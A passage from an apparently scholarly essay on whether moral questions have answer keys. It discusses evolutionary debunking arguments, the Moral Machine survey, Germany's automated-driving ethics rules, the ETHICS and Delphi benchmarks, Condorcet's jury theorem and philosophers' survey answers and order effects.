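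Realists might say that there is no relation between moral truth and the influence of natural selection on our values. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. It could arrive, but only by luck. Or they might say that selection favoured people who grasped moral truths. Street thinks this is bad science, because it is simpler to suppose that certain values made people behave in ways that helped them to reproduce. We can explain why parents look after their children without assuming that they ought to. In her view, anti-realists avoid the dilemma, because if moral truth depends on people's attitudes, it is no coincidence that the two are related.

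In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the claim that moral attitudes track moral facts against the three main objections to it. Enoch suggests that moral attitudes could match moral facts without tracking them. If survival is at least somewhat good, and selection led people to value what helps them survive, then their values will often be correct even though the moral facts did not cause them. Critics object that Enoch assumes a moral truth when he should explain how we could know any. He can reply that we cannot show that our eyes are reliable without using our senses either.

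Other realists reply that Street's argument would also undermine reasons for belief. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a teaching handout, explains that it seems much less plausible that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. Street has accepted this consequence and extended her anti-realism to reasons for belief. T. M. Scanlon holds that different subjects have their own standards of truth, which may allow a realist to do without tracking. *Reason monolithism* (2023) accepts that this avoids Street's dilemma but argues that Scanlon faces a revised version of it.

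Slavery is a difficult case for a purely evolutionary argument because, as Huemer points out, attitudes changed much too quickly for genes to explain the shift. He welcomes the idea that selection made people loyal to their own group and ready to exploit outsiders, because it casts doubt on the planters' beliefs and not on the abolitionists'. But the sympathy that moved many abolitionists probably has an evolutionary history too. Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, advises Street's side to draw on other kinds of history besides evolution. They could then ask of Pleasants's explanation, as Street asks of selection, why the growth of wage labour would lead people towards an independent moral truth.

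### Arguing with a consistent defender of slavery

Abraham Lincoln worked out part of an answer to defenders of slavery in a private note from about 1854. He argued that if a white man may enslave a black man because his own skin is lighter, then the first man he meets with fairer skin may enslave him. If greater intelligence gives him the right, anyone more intelligent may enslave him. If he may enslave others because it serves his interests, anyone who would benefit from enslaving him may do so. Lincoln showed that the defender's own principles would also justify enslaving the defender, so he did not have to assume that slavery is wrong.

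Most defenders would be embarrassed to conclude that a cleverer man may enslave them, but a consistent one could accept it. R. M. Hare called people fanatics if they would hold to such an ideal even against their own interests, and he thought there were few of them. The defender might also choose the principle that people of one descent may enslave people of another. If asked why ancestry should matter so much, he could reply that it just does. His principle would be arbitrary and cruel, but it would not contradict itself.

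William Tolhurst argued in 1987 that the mere possibility of moral disagreement between equally informed and skilled reasoners is a serious problem for realists. He reasoned that if a moral belief is justified, nobody could match the believer in every respect relevant to justification and still believe the opposite. But for any moral belief, someone could have the same factual information and reasoning skill and still deny it. If nothing else is relevant to justification, no moral belief is justified, at least as realists understand moral beliefs.

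Tolhurst himself considered the argument inconclusive. A realist might say that people also need a special ability to recognise moral truths, but would then have to explain how it works. Someone who reasons perfectly but has never seriously imagined being a slave may be missing something important. Realists could say that imagination helps people see that slavery is wrong, while expressivists could say it changes their attitudes.

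The defender's refusal to change his mind is not much evidence that slavery is permissible. He denies that the interests of the people he enslaves count equally with his own, so we would expect him to refuse whether or not slavery is wrong. But his refusal means that his opponents cannot demonstrate to him that slavery is wrong in the way the referee demonstrated the forgotten 1. They may still know that it is wrong, as the man accused of burglary knows that he is innocent. The accused man can rely on his memory of the evening, but philosophers disagree about what, if anything, people who judge that slavery is wrong can rely on in the same way.

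## Public opinion as the answer key in the Moral Machine and Delphi

AI researchers often mark machines' moral judgments against public opinion because they can collect and count opinions. But a poll of South Carolina's voters in 1860 would have made a terrible answer key for questions about slavery. The best-known collection of opinions comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a driverless car should kill when its brakes fail, which is a version of the trolley problem.

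### The Moral Machine experiment

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, report the results from the site, which they opened in June 2016. Each visitor saw a picture of two possible outcomes, one if a self-driving car stayed on course and one if it swerved. In one example, if the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against a "do not cross" signal. If it swerves, its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy, die instead. Visitors answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on an outcome.

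A program generated the dilemmas in sessions of 13. It filled each of the two groups with one to five characters of 20 kinds, including doctors, athletes, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats. One dilemma in each session was entirely random. The other twelve focused on six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each:

- humans or pets
- more characters or fewer
- young or old
- women or men
- fit or less fit
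- higher or lower social status

In every dilemma, the program also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve to save a group, whether the group's members were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This made about 26 million possible dilemmas, too many for the researchers to count the votes on each one.

Instead, they estimated each feature's average marginal component effect, which is how much the feature changed a group's chance of survival, averaged over all the other features. For age, this is the probability that respondents spared young characters minus the probability that they spared old ones, and it was 0.49. The program assigned the other features at random, so the young were as likely as the old to be passengers or to be crossing illegally, and these features should not distort the comparison. One group always survives, so a difference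 of 0.49 means that respondents spared the young in roughly three out of four such dilemmas.

Respondents most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They had weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of high status. When the researchers compared single characters with an ordinary adult, respondents were most inclined to spare a baby, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. They were less inclined to spare a criminal than a dog, but more inclined to spare a criminal than a cat.

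By December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions. They had found the site and chosen to play, so they were not a random sample. Most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college, and only 27 per cent of those who gave demographic information were women. The researchers reweighted the American answers to match the country's mix of age, sex, income and education, and the preferences kept the same direction and order, apart from the weak one between passengers and pedestrians. This suggests that imbalances in those four traits did not much distort the American results, but reweighting cannot correct for other differences between people who chose to play and people who did not.

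Preferences differed between countries. The researchers grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their nine preferences were, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists mainly of Latin America and places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Respondents from countries with more economic inequality also treated characters of high and low status more unequally. Mackie could have used this as an example of moral codes that reflect how people live.

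Awad and colleagues argue that companies and governments should know what the public wants, because people will not buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find unacceptable. A survey is good evidence of what the public wants, and they do not claim that the majority is right. But the paper ends more ambitiously, by presenting machine ethics as a chance for a community to decide what it believes is right and make machines follow it without fail. Doing this requires a reason to trust the community's opinion, as well as a survey that records it.

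### The German ethics commission

The German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving had already tried to settle similar questions by discussion. Its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car company executives and a Catholic bishop. The commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), set out 20 rules, some of which conflict with what visitors to the website preferred.

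| Contrast | Moral Machine respondents | German commission |
|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals | Strong preference for humans | Human life has top priority (Rule 7) |
| More or fewer lives | Strong preference for saving more | Nobody may offset victims against one another, but general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable (Rule 9) |
| Young or old | Strong preference for the young | No distinction by age (Rule 9) |
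| Women or men, fit or less fit | Weaker preferences for women and the fit | No distinction by gender or physical constitution (Rule 9) |

Christoph Lütge, a professor of business ethics who sat on the commission, explained the rule on age in the Technical University of Munich interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. Asked whether a car should hit a child or an older person, he replied that human dignity is inviolable, so a car should not choose based on a person's characteristics. Respondents who spared the child could answer that an older person has already had many of the years that the child would lose. Both reasons are serious, and neither side can demonstrate to the other that its own should prevail.

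In Rule 8, the commission went further and held that programmers cannot standardise a genuine choice between one life and another, because it depends on the actual situation. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law, but a court looking back at the circumstances may decide that he was not culpable. The commission thought that programmers could not easily turn such judgments into rules written in advance. If the commission was right, an answer key for these cases would leave out details that the correct answer depends on.

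According to Kirchmair's *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2023), the report prepared the way for Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021. The law bars cars from ranking lives by personal characteristics but does not expressly forbid them to compare numbers of people, according to *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a guide by the law firm CMS. A car that followed the Moral Machine's respondents on age would therefore break German law. This doesn't show that the respondents were wrong, since legislators can be wrong too.

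The commission and the public may also disagree less than it seems. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the website's format created the apparent preference for treating lives unequally. Visitors who thought a car should ignore age could not say so. When Bigman and Gray changed the format, people overwhelmingly wanted cars to treat different lives equally. The two results are compatible, because a person can want cars to ignore age and still pick the child when forced to choose. But they would produce opposite answer keys, and a researcher cannot decide which format to use by collecting more votes.

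### Turning votes into a score

To grade a machine against the Moral Machine, a researcher has to turn millions of choices into one answer for each case. *The Moral Machine experiment* did not do this, but *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which shares some of its authors, proposes a method. It uses 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 voters, or about 14 each. The system describes each outcome by 22 features, such as the number of pregnant women among the victims, estimates how much weight each voter gives to each feature, and averages the weights over all the voters. The car then chooses the outcome with the higher weighted total.

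Each voter had seen only a tiny fraction of the possible cases, so the researchers did not know what all 1.3 million voters would have chosen in any particular case. The system instead predicts how they would have voted. The researchers could test their method of combining votes on invented data, but not on the real voters.

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) argues that averaging can also be unfair to minorities. Suppose 70 per cent of voters care only about how many people die, and 30 per cent care only about how old the victims are. Averaging their views gives the number of deaths a weight of 0.7 and age a weight of 0.3. When the two conflict, the car follows the minority only if the difference in age is more than 7/3 times the difference in deaths, on a common scale. If cases are spread evenly over every balance of the two, the minority gets its way in about 26 per cent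 of the disputed cases, slightly less than its share of the population. Voters were not asked whether 26 per cent is fair, which is itself a moral question.

Other researchers compare a language model's overall pattern of preferences with the human one. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023), an early example, estimated the nine effects for several models and calculated the distance between the two sets of numbers. If the model's effects are m₁ to m₉ and the human ones are h₁ to h₉, the distance is

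√((m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²).

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) used the same measure with 10,000 scenarios for each of its standard models. A distance of zero means a model's average preferences match those of the website's visitors. A model that followed the German rule and ignored age would have an age effect of 0, compared with 0.49 for people, so its distance would be at least 0.49 even if it matched them on everything else.

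Under this measure, no machine could show that it judges better than the public. Any departure from average opinion counts against it, whether the machine has noticed something important or made a mistake. It could still come closer to the average than most individual people do, which would make it better than they are at representing public opinion.

A researcher could also use a separate key for each country. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) does so for robots that language models control, using scores on which 0 marks the weakest preference among 117 countries and 1 the strongest:

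| Preference | USA | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing more people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Sparing the young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Sparing higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's score of 0.00 means its respondents had the weakest preference for sparing more people, not that they had none. The researchers apply these keys to robot dilemmas in which nobody dies. Even for a relativist, who might welcome such keys, a person's view about whom a car should kill may be a poor guide to whom a robot should help first. The status score raises a more basic doubt. If respondents in Mexico favoured the rich because they had grown up with inequality, a robot that gets full marks there will help preserve that inequality.

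### ETHICS and Delphi

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking about everyday conduct and leaving out cases that divide people. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues did this in 2020 with ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 examples. Its five parts cover justice, deontology, virtue, utilitarianism (a form of consequentialism that measures results by well-being) and commonsense morality. In the deontology part, a model decides whether someone has a reasonable excuse for not doing what another person asks. Paid workers wrote most of the examples, other workers labelled them again, and the researchers discarded those on which the workers disagreed. They also took longer stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were to blame, keeping only those on which at least 95 per cent of voters agreed.

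The best model tested in the ETHICS paper got about 85 per cent of the commonsense questions right, and about 59 per cent of a harder set chosen to be difficult for models. Those models were far weaker than today's, but filtering the stories for voter agreement still limits what the benchmark can show. On a story where 95 per cent of voters agree, a voter picked at random has a 95 per cent chance of matching the answer key. A machine with a perfect score would beat the average voter by at most five points, and only by siding with the majority every time. Like the easy scenarios in MoralChoice, ETHICS is mainly useful for identifying weak models.

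Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, gave verdicts on any act a visitor typed in. Its makers trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million moral judgments they compiled from earlier datasets, including the commonsense part of ETHICS. They reported that human raters accepted up to 92.1 per cent of its answers, compared with 52.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3 without special training. The raters judged whether the answers seemed right to them, so the figure measures how often they agreed with a machine trained on other people's judgments.

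Visitors soon found answers that almost nobody would accept. Delphi rated genocide as acceptable if it made everybody happy, and being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that it also rated "becoming a robot" as bad but "becoming a cyborg" as acceptable. The genocide answer shows how a high average can hide a serious fault. Delphi had learned that a phrase about making people happy usually goes with good deeds, and it applied that pattern even to genocide. If an arithmetic program got 92 sums in 100 right but gave a million as the answer to two plus two, its users would stop trusting its other answers.

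Critics in natural-language processing, Delphi's own field, objected to the project itself as well as its mistakes. They argued that Delphi took crowd workers' opinions out of context and presented them as authoritative verdicts for which nobody was accountable. Other researchers gave Delphi standard morality questionnaires and found that it tended to reproduce the principles of the groups that had supplied its labels. Its makers replied that Delphi was a research prototype for studying the promise and limits of such systems, and that nobody should use it for advice. They added that machines already make decisions with moral consequences, so refusing to teach them about morality would not make them neutral.

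The reply is a reasonable defence of the research, but it concedes the main point about the answer key. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, presents Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgments of American participants. Anyone can check such a prediction by asking more Americans. It was much harder to defend the claim that an answer such as "It's wrong" told visitors what was wrong.

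Researchers still use the Norm Bank to test other models, although the demonstration has ended. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, took 500 of its situations and added short irrelevant passages, such as a description of a foul smell or a pleasant picnic. Unpleasant passages made one small model, Qwen3-4B, more likely to answer "It's wrong". The average increase was over 20 per cent compared with no passage and over 15 per cent compared with a neutral one, so the extra text alone does not explain it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed no clear change on these questions. Some psychologists say smells can affect people's moral judgments too. Shaw and colleagues could find the fault in Qwen3-4B without an answer key, because an unrelated smell cannot make an act such as lying worse.

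### LaCroix and Luccioni's argument

LaCroix and Luccioni use the Moral Machine as their main example when they argue that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics. Their argument has three steps:

1. Survey data describe what people say they want and do not tell us what a machine ought to do.
2. A key that measured whether decisions are in fact ethical would need moral facts, and philosophers dispute whether there are any.
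3. Even if there are moral facts, no dataset can include all the rare situations a machine will meet.

The first step applies Hume's point about "is" and "ought". *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes a similar objection and adds that clever methods of combining preferences do not help, because the result is still a fact about people's preferences. The argument that following the preferences is right because it maximises utility depends on a consequentialist theory that many people reject. Respondents may also have had something other than utility in mind.

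This step is logically correct, but a researcher can close the gap by adding a premise. The premise could be that most people are usually right about such things, that a machine on public roads ought to do what the public wants, or, as relativists hold, that the public's standards determine what is right for that public. A doubter can reject any of these, but a researcher who states one openly has not committed a fallacy.

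LaCroix and Luccioni consider an objection to their second step. Perhaps researchers could mark a machine's moral answers even if there are no moral facts, just as they can mark its answers when it learns to tell pictures of unicorns from pictures of horses. LaCroix and Luccioni reply that the pictures are real even though unicorns are not, and that people agree about what a unicorn looks like. If there are no moral facts, they argue, nobody can have accurate data on morality.

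The reply succeeds against error theorists who want to keep talking about ethical scores, but other anti-realists can still write answer keys. A relativist can write one by recording a society's standards, and could object to the Moral Machine because most of its respondents were young men. A constructivist could object that hurried visitors' clicks are weak evidence of what suitably placed people would accept. An expressivist can write a key that she endorses and defend each answer in it.

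LaCroix and Luccioni call survey data a poor proxy for the moral facts, but if there are no moral facts, the data cannot be a proxy for them at all. In that case, the problem is that the benchmark is labelled as a measure of ethics when it measures agreement with a survey. This is still a serious complaint, because a company could advertise its car as more ethical than a rival's when the car only matches the survey more closely. LaCroix and Luccioni point out that companies have a further reason to misuse the label, since customers may prefer a car that always protects its passengers, even if the ethical choice is to swerve into a barrier.

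As for the third step, the Moral Machine shows why more data may not help. Its 26 million dilemmas all have the same form, with two groups, certain death for one of them, and a car that identifies every child and criminal without error. None includes a relative of the respondent. LaCroix and Luccioni mention that Google's photo-tagging program labelled two black people as gorillas. Google responded by removing "gorilla" from the possible labels, which prevented that insult but did not make the program any better at recognising people. Gaps like these make a high score less reassuring, but they do not show that the questions being scored have no correct answers.

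They recommend that researchers measure how well a machine matches certain values, rather than how ethical it is, and state which values and whose. This would make the labels more accurate. A German engineer would then have to say whether her car follows the commission, the website's visitors or the people whom Bigman and Gray questioned. She would still have to decide which of them it ought to follow, and she could not settle that from the survey results.

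### When a majority is evidence of the truth

Of the three premises that could close the gap, only the claim that most people are usually right would make public opinion evidence about independent moral facts. The French mathematician Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, shows when a majority can be trusted in this way. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and an odd number of people vote on it, each with the same chance p of being right, independently of the others. If p is more than one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. If p is less than one half, adding voters makes the majority almost certain to be wrong.

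For example, suppose three voters are each independently right with probability 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, since any of the three could be wrong. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, slightly higher than a single voter's 0.6.

If each of 101 voters independently has a 0.6 probability of being right, the probability that exactly k of them are right is C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, where C(101, k) is the number of ways of choosing k voters out of 101. A majority needs at least 51 voters, so the probability that the majority is right is the sum of this expression for k from 51 to 101, which is about 0.98. If each voter is right with probability 0.4 instead, it is about 0.02.

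| Chance that each voter is right | Number of voters | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | about 65% |
| 0.6 | 101 | about 98% |
| 0.4 | 101 | about 2% |
| 0.501 | 1,000,001 | about 98% |
| 0.499 | 1,000,001 | about 2% |

The last two rows matter most for a survey as large as the Moral Machine. With a million independent voters, the majority is almost always right if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and almost always wrong if each is slightly more likely to be wrong. A huge sample measures opinion very precisely, but it can't show which of the two rows applies.

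Condorcet assumed that the question has a correct answer. His theorem cannot prove that one exists, so an error theorist can accept the mathematics and still ignore the vote. He also assumed a value for p. In arithmetic, a referee can estimate p by giving the voters sums she has already checked. To do the same for moral questions, she would already need the moral answer key that she hoped to get from the vote.

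She can't work it out from the votes themselves either. If 61 of 101 people choose one answer, that is about what we would expect if voters are right 60 per cent of the time and the majority is correct, or if they are right 40 per cent of the time and the majority is wrong. Nor would it be enough to test people on questions that nobody disputes, such as whether it is wrong to burn babies for fun. They might all do well and still have no special insight into whom a car should hit, just as someone who can add may be hopeless at calculus.

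Moral opinions are also far from independent, because people get many of them from the same parents, schools and religions. Suppose each voter has a 70 per cent chance of being right on three quarters of questions, but a shared prejudice cuts that to 30 per cent on the rest. Each voter is still right 60 per cent of the time overall. But the majority in a group of 101 will be right almost every time on the ordinary questions and wrong almost every time on the others, so it will be right about 75 per cent of the time rather than 98. Adding another million voters with the same prejudice would not help. For example, a shared prejudice and a shared interest misled majorities about slavery for centuries.

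A majority is therefore good evidence when we have some other reason to think the voters are well informed, reasonably impartial and not copying one another. The Moral Machine's respondents had no personal stake in the imaginary crashes, but they answered quickly, resembled one another in age and education, and saw none of the arguments that persuaded the German commission.

### Whether people think moral questions have correct answers

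LaCroix and Luccioni describe the belief in objective moral values as the "commonsense" view. Psychologists have tested whether most people hold it. In an influential 2008 study, Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley gave students four kinds of statements: scientific or historical facts, moral claims, social conventions and matters of taste. The students said how strongly they agreed with each statement and whether it was true, false or a matter of opinion. They also learned that someone else disagreed with them, and said whether that person was mistaken or whether neither of them had to be.

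On average, the students considered moral claims nearly as objective as facts and much more objective than conventions or tastes. But they differed greatly in how they treated particular moral claims. They tended to treat the wrongness of robbing a bank or of racial discrimination as a matter of truth, and the permissibility of abortion or assisted dying as a matter of opinion, even when they felt strongly about it. In later work, Goodwin and Darley found that people consider a moral claim more objective when they think others agree with it.

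Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Cole Wright suspected that such questions confuse people. Someone who says that abortion has no correct answer might mean only that nobody can prove one, or that it depends on the circumstances. In a study published in 2020, they first explained the possible positions to participants, checked that they understood, and offered a wider range of answers, including several kinds of anti-realism. Most answers were anti-realist, but they varied in kind, and participants often changed position between questions. If these results are typical, the belief that morality is objective is not simply the commonsense view, and writers of moral benchmarks cannot assume that the public shares their idea of a correct answer.

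Neither study settles whether moral questions have correct answers, for the same reason Turing rejected using a Gallup poll to decide whether machines can think. But both affect how we should read the Moral Machine. Condorcet's theorem applies to people who are trying to identify the correct answer. If many visitors thought there was no correct answer, they were choosing what they would like a car to do, so the majority's choice is not a collective guess about the truth.

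## Professional philosophers as the answer key

Specialists might provide a more reliable answer key than the public. Epoch AI relied on expert mathematicians for the answers to FrontierMath, and the obvious counterparts for moral questions are moral philosophers. The mathematicians made many mistakes, but reviewers could find them by reworking the problems. A philosopher's verdict on the trolley problem needs some other kind of support, such as agreement among philosophers or evidence that they judge moral questions better than other people do.

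### The PhilPapers surveys

In late 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to answer up to 100 questions. Most taught in the main English-speaking countries, and the rest had published in English. Their paper, *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, reports the answers of the 1,785 who completed the survey, about 23 per cent. Respondents could accept an answer or only lean towards it, and could choose more than one or write their own.

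| Question | Larger group | Smaller group | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaethics | Moral realism 62% | Moral anti-realism 26% | 12% |
| Switch | Turn the trolley 63% | Don't turn it 13% | 23% |
| Footbridge | Don't push 56% | Push 22% | 22% |
| Abortion in the first three months | Permissible 82% | Impermissible 13% | 5% |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible 75% | Permissible 18% | 7% |

They disagreed much more about ethical theories. Thirty-seven per cent favoured virtue ethics, which judges acts by what a person of good character would do. Thirty-two per cent favoured deontology and 31 per cent consequentialism. Some respondents favoured more than one theory, and no more than a quarter chose any one theory alone. So most of these philosophers think there are moral facts, but no theory of what makes acts right has majority support.

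The philosophers agreed most about certain practices, but less fully than mathematicians agree about sums. For example, 13 per cent thought early abortion impermissible. They split almost evenly over eating meat, with 48 per cent thinking it permissible in ordinary circumstances and 45 per cent disagreeing.

The trolley questions asked what one ought to do, so some of the "other" replies may come from philosophers who think turning the trolley is optional. The low response rate is another reason for caution. Bourget and Chalmers adjusted the results for gender and specialism, which lowered the share who would turn the trolley by about three percentage points, but they could not correct for unknown differences between people who replied and people who didn't.

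Their first survey, in 2009, had a higher response rate. Bourget and Chalmers report in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* that 47 per cent of philosophers at 99 leading departments took part (931 of 1,974). At comparable departments, support for moral realism rose from 56 per cent in 2009 to 60 per cent in 2020. Among people who answered both surveys, the share who would leave the switch alone rose from 6 to 11 per cent, the largest gain for any answer on the survey's measure of change.

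Thomson, who changed her own verdict in 2008, might have persuaded these philosophers, but much of their apparent change of mind may have come from the order of the questions. The 2020 survey added a question about the footbridge, and some respondents saw it before the question about the switch. Of those who chose one of the two main answers, 89 per cent would turn the trolley if the switch question came first, and 78 per cent if it came after the footbridge question. (One published table reverses these figures, but the text and a more detailed breakdown show that the order given here is right.) In 2009, when nobody saw a footbridge question, the figure for comparable departments was 90 per cent.

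### Order and wording

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of moral cases to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities, and varied which case came first. The order affected all three groups' judgments about equally.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, then looked for conditions that would reduce the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read about a runaway boxcar that they could divert with a switch, and about one that they could stop either by pushing a hiker in front of it or by dropping someone through a trapdoor. They rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

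On average, participants rated diverting the boxcar 3.2 (slightly good) if they read that case first and 4.2 (slightly bad) if they read it second. Psychologists often express such a shift as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings vary. Here *d* was 0.62, which counts as a medium effect. For pushing the hiker, *d* was only 0.18, and the average rating stayed above 5 in either order.

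Order also affected whether people gave both of their cases the same rating:

| Participants and cases | Same rating, switch first | Same rating, switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who read the switch and push cases | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who read the switch and trapdoor cases | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

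The comparison included only 99 ethics specialists, so their larger shift may be due to chance. But the experiment provides no evidence that specialising in ethics protects people from the order effect. Half the participants were told to reflect on each case and imagine variations of it, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order affected them just as much.

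Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested the effect of wording. In one case, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. Some participants read that Programme A will save 200 of them, while Programme B has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. On average, B also saves 200 (¼ × 800). Other participants read an equivalent description, in which 600 people will die under A, while under B there is a one in four chance that nobody will die and a three in four chance that all 800 will.

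Among the philosophers, 32 per cent chose the gamble when the first case they read was about saving people, and 79 per cent did when it was about people dying. The figures for the other participants were 43 and 83 per cent. Since the wording each philosopher saw first was random, roughly 47 per cent or more of them would have answered differently had they seen the other. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people may take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make their choices reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second case people read, but the effect was smaller.

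### How much the experiments show

Before these studies, some philosophers had dismissed experiments on moral intuitions because the participants had no training in philosophy. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this the expertise defence. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that it works only if philosophers' intuitions are both different from other people's and better. Their experiments found that philosophers' verdicts depended on whether a case described the reader's own act or someone else's. Non-philosophers showed an effect of about the same size in the opposite direction, so the difference between the groups does not show that philosophers' intuitions are better.

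The experiments are good evidence that philosophers have no special protection against irrelevant influences when they judge these cases, but they don't show that philosophers' moral opinions are generally unstable. Bourget and Chalmers looked for order effects between every pair of questions in their survey, 9,900 comparisons in all. Only one other effect was about as strong, and it may have been a coincidence.

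Someone might also change a verdict for a good reason after reading a second case, as Thomson did. A fairer test is to ask people about a general principle after everyone has read the same cases. In the 2012 study, 62 per cent of philosophers who read the switch case before the push case accepted the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46 per cent of those who read them in the opposite order. In the 2015 study the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, so the order effect disappeared.

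Experts in other fields have similar weaknesses. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which intelligence analysts were more susceptible than college students to the wording of the disease case, but nobody would infer that students know as much about intelligence work as analysts do. Someone compiling an answer key could vary the order and wording of the questions and average the results, as the MoralChoice researchers did with language models. This would remove the influence of order, though the average could still be wrong.

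### Singer's case for moral experts

In the mid-twentieth century, many leading philosophers denied that they had any special authority on moral questions. Ayer thought it silly and presumptuous for philosophers to pose as champions of virtue. C. D. Broad wrote that philosophers have no special information about right and wrong. Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing right from wrong mostly means caring about the difference, so an honest man is not an expert in anything.

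Singer (1972), in *Moral Experts*, argued that caring is not enough when values conflict, as when a rich man accidentally overpays you and you must choose between telling him and giving the extra money to famine relief. Someone who wonders whether to eat meat has to find out what animals can feel, how farmers treat them and whether people can stay healthy without meat. She then has to decide which facts matter, combine them with her moral views, and make sure that her liking for meat does not bias her. Singer concluded that someone who has plenty of time and is familiar with moral concepts and arguments can reasonably expect to reach a soundly based conclusion more often than other people.

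Singer makes a plausible case that some people are better than others at thinking about moral questions. But a journalist or a farmer might know more than a philosopher about how animals live, and a soundly based conclusion can still be false. Two careful people who start from different moral views could both follow his advice and still disagree about eating meat.

Specialists do lean towards Singer's view of meat. Among survey respondents who chose one of the main answers, 41 per cent of specialists in applied ethics thought eating meat permissible, compared with 55 per cent of other philosophers. The specialists may have learnt something that the others missed, or people who worry about animals may be more likely to take up applied ethics. A similar gap in the philosophy of religion gives reason to suspect the second explanation. Seventy-eight per cent of philosophers of religion believed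 in God, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers. Few atheists would accept this as expert testimony, because they would suspect that believers are more likely to choose the subject. The survey can't show which explanation is right in either case.

The view Singer opposed still has defenders. In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) divides opinions about philosophers' proper role in forming the public's moral beliefs into three groups. The first is that philosophers should have basically no role.

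### McGrath's objection

Sarah McGrath, who argued that disagreement can prevent people from having moral knowledge, also doubts that anyone can identify the moral experts. You can test a calculator on sums you have already checked, and a weather forecaster by waiting to see what happens, even if you know nothing about meteorology. Moral judgments have no such independent check.

We can score weather forecasters against outcomes that anyone can observe, but we have no such outcomes for checking philosophers' moral answers. In a common scoring method, a forecaster who gives rain a probability *p* scores (*p* − *o*)² for the day, where *o* is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. If it rains after one forecaster said 80 per cent and another said 30 per cent, the first scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the second (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Over a year, the better forecaster is the one with the lower average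 score.

Nobody can check by observation whether the bystander ought to turn the trolley. If you use your own verdict for *o*, people who agree with you will seem to be the experts. If you use the verdicts of respected philosophers, you need some reason to think they are experts. A consequentialist and a deontologist could each choose a panel this way, and each would find that it had an excellent record.

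There may be moral experts despite McGrath's objection. An expert might be like the man accused of burglary, who knows he is innocent but can't prove it. But an expert whom nobody can identify can't help someone write an answer key. *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts* (Archard, 2011) rejects the argument that there is no moral expertise because nobody can clearly identify the experts. It also rejects the argument from disagreement among philosophers, but still concludes that philosophers are not moral experts.

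### Track records and bad arguments

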